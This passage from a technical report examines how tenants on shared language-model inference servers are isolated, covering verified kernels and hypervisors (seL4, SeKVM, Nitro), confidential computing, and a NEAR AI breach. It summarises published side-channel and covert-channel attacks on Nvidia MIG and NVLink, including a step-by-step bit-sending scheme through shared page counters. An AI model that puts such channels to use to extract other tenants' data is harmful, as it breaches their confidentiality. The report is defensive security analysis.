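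Even so, it exposed a flaw in the original design. Loading the shared kernel data in a fixed order does not guarantee a known cache state, because that state also depends on how the cache chooses which lines to discard, which manufacturers rarely publish. The researchers concluded that with seL4's fixed schedule, almost all of this data can be private to a domain. The kernel accesses the small remainder in the same way at every switch.

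### Progress by late 2026

The proof is still incomplete. Work on it stopped when funding ran out and restarted in 2025. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison reported that the original method had left more than 685 broken proofs in three parts of the proof collection, not counting those already repaired.

The researchers now give each domain a fixed set of addresses instead of updating a set at every memory access. They are still proving, for the specification, that the kernel's references never lead outside the fixed set. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) shows how to carry this result down to the C code and demonstrates the method on a small part of the kernel. Nobody has yet done this for the rest.

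Domains that communicate are even harder to protect. Suppose domain S may send data to domain T through shared memory, but T must not send anything back. When T reads the data, it changes what is in the cache, and S can detect the difference in its own speed. Copying the data between private buffers at each switch closes this channel, but Sison reports an overhead of roughly 19% to 34% per page. Reserving cache colours for shared memory wastes cache space, since typical Arm boards have only 16 colours.

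Newer hardware may offer a better solution. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a RISC-V platform that lets software divide the last-level cache into parts of different sizes and flush one part at a time. A RISC-V task group is considering adding fence.t to the instruction set, according to Trustworthy Systems' project page on time protection, and the company PlanV plans to verify the hardware that implements the instruction. Until a standard requires such controls, an operator has to find a processor that includes them.

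### Programs that run at the same time

Flushing works only if one domain stops before the next starts. Some processors use hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one core at once, and those threads share the L1 caches and predictors continuously. Time protection therefore requires the operator to turn hyperthreading off or give both threads to the same domain. Domains on separate cores are easier to isolate because colouring keeps their data apart in the shared cache.

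Cores also share the connection to memory, so L slows down when H uses most of the bandwidth. This channel has no stored state to flush or colour. When they need to stop deliberate leaks, Ge and colleagues exclude the channel by letting only one domain run at a time. They accept it in public clouds because they think bandwidth attacks on unsuspecting victims are probably impossible. To recover a key, a spy needs to know which addresses the victim accessed, and the victim's bandwidth use doesn't reveal them. This argument is weaker for language models, because the amount of work itself reveals information. For example, the *PAGE404* attack estimated the length of another tenant's prompt from memory delays.

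A GPU batch has no switch between tenants. One serving engine processes all their requests in the same step, and it runs as a single program in a single domain. Time protection could separate the engine from other programs, but it could not separate the tenants inside the engine. It also would not stop leaks through the shared prefix cache, because the engine's own software creates the difference in response times between cached and uncached prefixes.

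Making tenants take turns would restore the switches but remove the benefit of batching. Suppose a decode step takes 20 milliseconds, mostly to read the model's weights, and serves 32 tenants. If each tenant needs a separate step, everyone waits 640 milliseconds per token instead of 20. On a CPU, where programs already take turns, time protection slows them by a few per cent.

The argument of *Can We Prove Time Protection?* could apply to a batch in another way. L's response time must not depend on anything other tenants can influence. In an inference engine, they can influence the prefix cache, the supply of free pages, the queue and the batch itself. Salts already divide the prefix cache between tenants. An operator could also give each tenant a fixed number of pages and a fixed place in the batch, and pad every step to the longest time a full batch can take. This would be much faster than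 running one tenant at a time, because tenants would still share each read of the weights.

But unused places would stay empty, and every step would take as long as the worst case. If a full batch of very long conversations needs 50 milliseconds per step, a tenant who could have received 50 tokens per second gets 20, even when the server is nearly idle. The operator would also need a reliable upper limit on how long a GPU step takes. The seL4 researchers don't yet have such a limit for their own kernel, which is far smaller and runs on one core.

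## Isolation on cloud GPU servers: verified hypervisors, GPU partitions and confidential computing

A server for language models has dozens of CPU cores, several GPUs, and network cards that write directly into its memory. seL4's information-flow theorem does not apply to such a machine, because it assumes a single core and no direct memory access (DMA). Cloud providers separate customers with hypervisors, GPU partitions and encrypted memory. Some hypervisors now have confidentiality proofs, but GPU partitions have none, and researchers have repeatedly found leaks between partitions.

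### SeKVM: a small verified core inside a large hypervisor

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines (VMs) on one computer, each with its own operating system. KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, has more than two million lines of code including the kernel around it, far too many to verify. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore split it in two to create SeKVM, described in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. A core of 3,800 lines, KCore, controls the page tables that determine which physical memory each VM can reach. Everything else, including the Linux kernel, still schedules VMs and emulates devices, but it runs with fewer privileges and can access a VM's memory only if KCore allows it. The proof assumes that this larger part is hostile, so a bug in it cannot expose a VM's data.

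Its confidentiality theorem, checked with the proof assistant Coq, concerns two runs that differ only in one VM's private data. The other VMs and the untrusted part of the hypervisor observe the same things in both runs, whatever they do. The exception is data that a VM deliberately sends out, for instance to a disk or over the network. The proof replaces such data with arbitrary numbers that don't depend on the VM's secrets. This is reasonable if the VM encrypts everything it sends, but the hypervisor doesn't check that it does.

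On a multicore machine, a function can leak data even if its final result is correct. Suppose KCore should map VM B's page 5 to physical page 80, while physical page 81 holds VM A's data. A faulty function writes 81 into B's page table, then corrects it to 80. The final table matches the specification, so earlier methods of proving refinement would have accepted the function. But B may have a second virtual processor running on another core, and the hardware keeps using the table while KCore changes it. B can therefore read A's page between the two writes. Li and colleagues' method requires the specification to include every intermediate change visible to other cores, so the faulty function fails verification.

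The confidentiality proof also exposed bugs in earlier versions of SeKVM. When a VM received a 2 MB page, KCore checked the owner of only the first of the 512 small pages inside it. Another bug let devices use DMA to reach memory that already belonged to a VM. Proving that the code matched its specification had not revealed most of these bugs, because the specification was insecure.

Restructuring KVM took one person-year and the proofs took two. On an eight-core Arm server, basic hypervisor operations took 17% to 28% longer than with ordinary KVM. Most applications ran about as fast as with ordinary KVM, and less than 10% slower than without a hypervisor. Performance was worst when the VM sent large amounts of data over the network, because it had to call KCore for every packet.

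SeKVM's theorem covers multicore processors and devices that use DMA, both of which seL4's theorem excludes. For DMA, it relies on a hardware unit that restricts which memory each device can reach. But Li and colleagues exclude all side channels, including timing.

### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put a similar design into production. It announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor (InfoQ, 2026). The existing Nitro Hypervisor still controls which VMs to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their data directly. It must send requests to the Isolation Engine, which checks each one.

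AWS engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust and verified it in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for seL4. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* reports that the model and proofs total 330,000 lines. The proofs show that the engine meets its specification, has no runtime errors, is memory-safe, and preserves the confidentiality and integrity of each VM's data.

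AWS proved the first three properties together and used a different technique for confidentiality and integrity. The confidentiality theorem resembles seL4's unwinding condition, except that it allows a VM to release certain information. The theorem implies that the engine always wipes a VM's memory before reusing it, so the next VM finds no leftover data.

The proof covers less than the first announcement suggested. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) wrote that AWS had verified the engine's behaviour for "all operations". In the summary of a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues say the proof covers power management, various utilities, the calls that manage VMs and part of the handling of memory faults. It does not yet cover the management of PCI devices and virtual interrupts. That part would be essential on a GPU server, because GPUs and network cards usually connect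 through PCI.

The proof also depends on assumptions, including a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, according to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. A laptop can check 250,000 lines of this proof in half an hour, according to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, so reviewers would spend most of their time judging whether the theorem and its assumptions match the real system.

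None of the proved properties concerns response times. AWS handles CPU timing channels by restricting how customers share hardware. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers' VMs never share first- or second-level caches or run threads on the same core. This removes many of the channels that time protection closes by flushing, but the proof does not cover this restriction.

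### What Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU divides

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one data-centre GPU into as many as seven instances. Nvidia says that each instance has its own compute units and its own path through the memory system, with separate cache banks, memory controllers and memory buses. MIG therefore partitions the cache in hardware, as cache colouring does in software. Nvidia advertises the instances as "fully isolated".

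*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) showed that MIG left one component undivided: all instances shared the last-level TLB, a cache of recent address translations. Ordinary programs seldom reach it because the smaller TLBs in front of it hold most of the translations they need. But a program can deliberately access enough pages to compete for the shared entries, and a program in another instance can detect the effect. On a commercial cloud, two cooperating programs sent up to 31,000 bits per second this way with about 99.8% accuracy. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about eight milliseconds. In a preliminary test without a cooperating sender, the researchers could also tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using.

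Nvidia's later Hopper generation leaked through the cache that MIG does divide. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Behind Bars* that programs in one instance cannot push another instance's data out of this cache. However, a memory barrier, which forces memory operations to happen in order, slows certain reads in all instances. On the H100 and H200, launching a GPU kernel triggers such a barrier. Running a language model involves thousands of launches, so an attacker who keeps timing these reads can see the timing pattern of the launches in a neighbour's model.

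From this rhythm, the attacker could identify which of 20 models the neighbour was running, with about 94% accuracy. It also revealed answer lengths, because kernels follow each other more closely during decode than during prefill. For a small model producing answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack found the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. This worked for one request at a time. In a larger batch, the attacker could see when requests finished but could not tell which prompt each length belonged to.

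The *PAGE404* study found another shared component in Nvidia's GH200, a chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. The GPU counts how often it accesses each page of CPU memory, and after 256 accesses the driver moves the page into GPU memory. All MIG instances share one pool of counters, which a program can exhaust by accessing about 360 to 380 pages. Two programs can use this to send a bit:

1. The receiver accesses one of its pages 254 times.
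2. To send a 1, the sender accesses enough pages of its own to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver accesses its page twice more. If the page moves, the counter was still there and the bit is 0. If the page stays, the bit is 1.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues used this principle to send data between instances at about 8,500 bits per second. The instances also share a driver, and from its delays the researchers estimated the length of a neighbour's prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average. Nvidia replied that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. Nvidia is right that the leak is coarse, since the attack recovers lengths and program types, not text, but full isolation would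 also hide the length of a tenant's prompt.

MIG is also a poor fit for large models. Splitting an 80 GB GPU seven ways leaves less than 12 GB per instance, while the compressed version of GLM 5.2 needs 421 GB. A model small enough to fit still needs a separate copy of its weights in each instance.

### Separate GPUs in the same server

Giving each tenant a whole GPU avoids the leaks inside a GPU, but the GPUs may still be connected. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied one such connection, Nvidia's NVLink, on two older GPUs, the P100 and V100. When programs on different GPUs use the same link, they slow each other down, and the GPU's performance counters include traffic from all of them. They also found that an attacker in one Google Cloud VM could see another VM's traffic in these counters, even though each VM had its own GPUs and the two did not communicate. Nvidia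 had released a patch that restricts the counters, but a customer could install an older driver without it. From the traffic, the researchers identified which 3D character another VM was rendering, with a score above 88%.

GPUs in the same server still share the CPU's memory when NVLink doesn't connect them. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a timing channel between such GPUs through this memory, and concludes that assigning tenants to separate GPUs does not isolate them.

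| Shared component | GPUs | Covert channel, bits per second | What a spy learned about a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | Ampere with MIG | Up to 31,000 | Machine-learning framework |
| Effect of memory barriers | H100 and H200 with MIG | 1,570 | Model and answer length |
| Page counters | GH200 with MIG | 8,500 | Which of ten programs was running |
| Driver | GH200 with MIG | 8,100 | Model and prompt length |
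| NVLink | P100 and V100, separate GPUs | 70,590 | Application, or 3D character |

The speeds require a sender that cooperates with the receiver. The last column matters more to customers of an inference service, and none of its entries is the text of a prompt. As with LeftoverLocals, the attacker must be able to run programs on the server.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Hypervisors and partitions protect customers from each other, but the company that runs the server can still read all their data. Confidential computing addresses this by having the processor encrypt a VM's memory, so the hypervisor and anyone who controls it can read only encrypted data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's version for GPUs depends on a CPU feature of this kind, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV.

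Encryption alone does not tell customers what software will read their data once it is inside the VM. Attestation does, by having the hardware sign a certificate that identifies the code. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how AI providers combine the two:

1. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the program built from it.
2. The hardware of the protected machine signs a certificate of the code it is running.
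3. The customer's software compares the certificate with the published fingerprint, then encrypts the prompt for that machine.
4. Inside the machine, a proxy decrypts the prompt and passes it to the serving engine.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published white papers on private inference. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which smaller providers such as NEAR AI and Phala already sell.

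After the last step, the engine has every tenant's prompt in readable form, so this design does not prevent leaks between requests in the same engine. If the faulty version of SGLang from the Workers AI incident had run on a protected machine, the certificate would have correctly identified it, and customers would still have received answers based on other people's cache pages. A prefix cache shared between tenants would also leak through timing, as it does on an unprotected server.

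### The NEAR AI incident

Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. The attacker used SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights, which can run code contained in the data it receives. Operators are supposed to protect this function with a password, but NEAR AI had not set one, and a flaw in its own proxy let a request from outside reach the function.

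According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and reached 18 agents on an older system outside the protected environment. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment.

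The administrative function ran code that the attacker had sent it. That code ran inside the protected environment, where the engine needs readable data, while the memory stayed encrypted to everyone outside. The account does not suggest that the hardware protection failed, nor does it describe a memory-safety error.

Attestation helped outsiders look for the problem by establishing which code was running, but they still had to find the bugs themselves. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, reviewed each published version of the software. In August it noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed both the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

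Other incidents involved gaps around the protected machine. According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Venice, a reseller, encrypts prompts all the way to the protected machine, but the key for encrypting the answer travels outside that encryption. Anyone who controlled Venice's server could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed this flaw.

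### Why a proof below the engine cannot separate its tenants

Suppose tenants A and B send requests to one serving engine running in a single VM on SeKVM. The hypervisor's theorem holds for any software in the VM, including an engine that deliberately sends A's answers to B. Such an engine breaks no rule that the hypervisor enforces, because it reads and writes only its own memory. The theorem therefore can't imply that A and B are isolated from each other.

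The same argument applies to the Nitro Isolation Engine, MIG and confidential computing. They can separate A from B only if each tenant has its own engine, and therefore its own copy of the model, in its own VM or partition. A proof that tenants sharing a batch are isolated has to cover the engine itself and specify which parts of its data belong to which tenant.

Proofs at lower levels are still necessary. If another VM could change the engine's memory, a proof about the engine's code would no longer guarantee how the engine behaves.

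### What a proof for a whole server would have to include

*Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (2024) proves, down to individual clock cycles, that a multicore RISC-V design can isolate programs as if they ran on physically separate machines. None of the proofs discussed so far covers a GPU.

| Part of the server | What the proof has to show | Closest result |
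|---|---|---|
| CPU | No tenant can affect state that changes another's speed | Proof for a RISC-V design |
| Hypervisor | VMs cannot read or change each other's data | SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine, without timing |
| GPU hardware and firmware | Registers, local memory, TLBs and counters carry nothing between tenants | Tests and attack studies |
| GPU driver | It clears memory, and one tenant's calls do not delay another's | Tests and attack studies |
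| DMA | Each device reaches only the memory it needs | SeKVM |
| Network transfers | No data arrives in a page after the page has changed hands | SGLang's repairs, without a proof |
| Page tables in the engine | Each request reads only pages written for it or for a cache it may share | Page tags and checksums |
| Prefix cache and scheduler | Other tenants' prompts do not affect response times | Proof for a simulated second scheduler |
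| Model and GPU kernels | Each answer depends only on its own request | Automatic check of model graphs, and batch-invariant kernels |
| Gateway | Every request and answer carries the right tenant's identity | Ordinary access checks |

These results don't yet combine into a proof of isolation for the whole system. Each proof has to establish what the one above it assumes, but several assume things that nobody has proved. For example, the check on model graphs assumes that the KV cache doesn't leak, and a proof about the cache would have to assume that the GPU reads exactly the pages the engine lists. Outsiders can't easily prove this because Nvidia doesn't publish enough about its hardware. Researchers had to work out how the TLB was built before they could find that it was shared.

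An engineer could reduce the work by borrowing SeKVM's approach and moving the record of who owns each cache page into a small trusted core, which would check every list of pages before the GPU used it. A bug in the scheduler or web interface would then not give one tenant's pages to another. But the core would also have to track which pages prefill had filled, which writes were still crossing the network, and which tenant should receive each answer.

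SeKVM needed 32,700 lines of proof and specification for its 3,800 lines of code, a ratio of about nine to one. At that ratio, an engine core of 20,000 lines would need around 170,000 lines of proof and specification, roughly half as many as the Nitro Isolation Engine. That seems achievable, especially now that language models can write many of the proofs. The GPU is the larger obstacle, since only its maker has the full design. Preventing leaks through response times would also require the fixed places and padding estimated in the previous section.

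### The cost of a server for each tenant

Dedicated hardware avoids most of these questions. If each tenant has a server with its own engine, no other tenant's data can be in its memory pools or caches, and no other tenant's requests share its batches. The operator still has to wipe the server before reassigning it, and the gateway and network must still deliver each request to the right place. The 2023 ChatGPT leak, for example, happened in a connection pool outside the model's GPUs.

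The cost depends mainly on how much each tenant uses. Let $a$ be the fraction of a server's capacity that an average tenant needs, and $u$ the average utilisation of shared servers. With $N$ tenants, the operator needs $N$ dedicated servers or $Na/u$ shared ones, so

$$\frac{\text{dedicated servers}}{\text{shared servers}} = \frac{N}{N a/u} = \frac{u}{a}$$

The table shows how many GPUs 100 tenants need for a model that takes eight GPUs, like the compressed GLM 5.2. It assumes that shared servers run at half their capacity on average.

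| Share of a server each tenant needs | Shared GPUs | Dedicated GPUs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 800 | 50 |
| 10% | 160 | 800 | 5 |
| 40% | 640 | 800 | 1.25 |

These numbers are illustrative, not market prices. They leave out the electricity saved when servers are idle and the spare capacity that a tenant with large peaks would need. But they show why a dedicated server can suit a bank or hospital that keeps it busy, but not a customer who sends a few prompts a day. For small customers, private caches on a shared server are far cheaper, although customers still share the engine, the batch and the queue.
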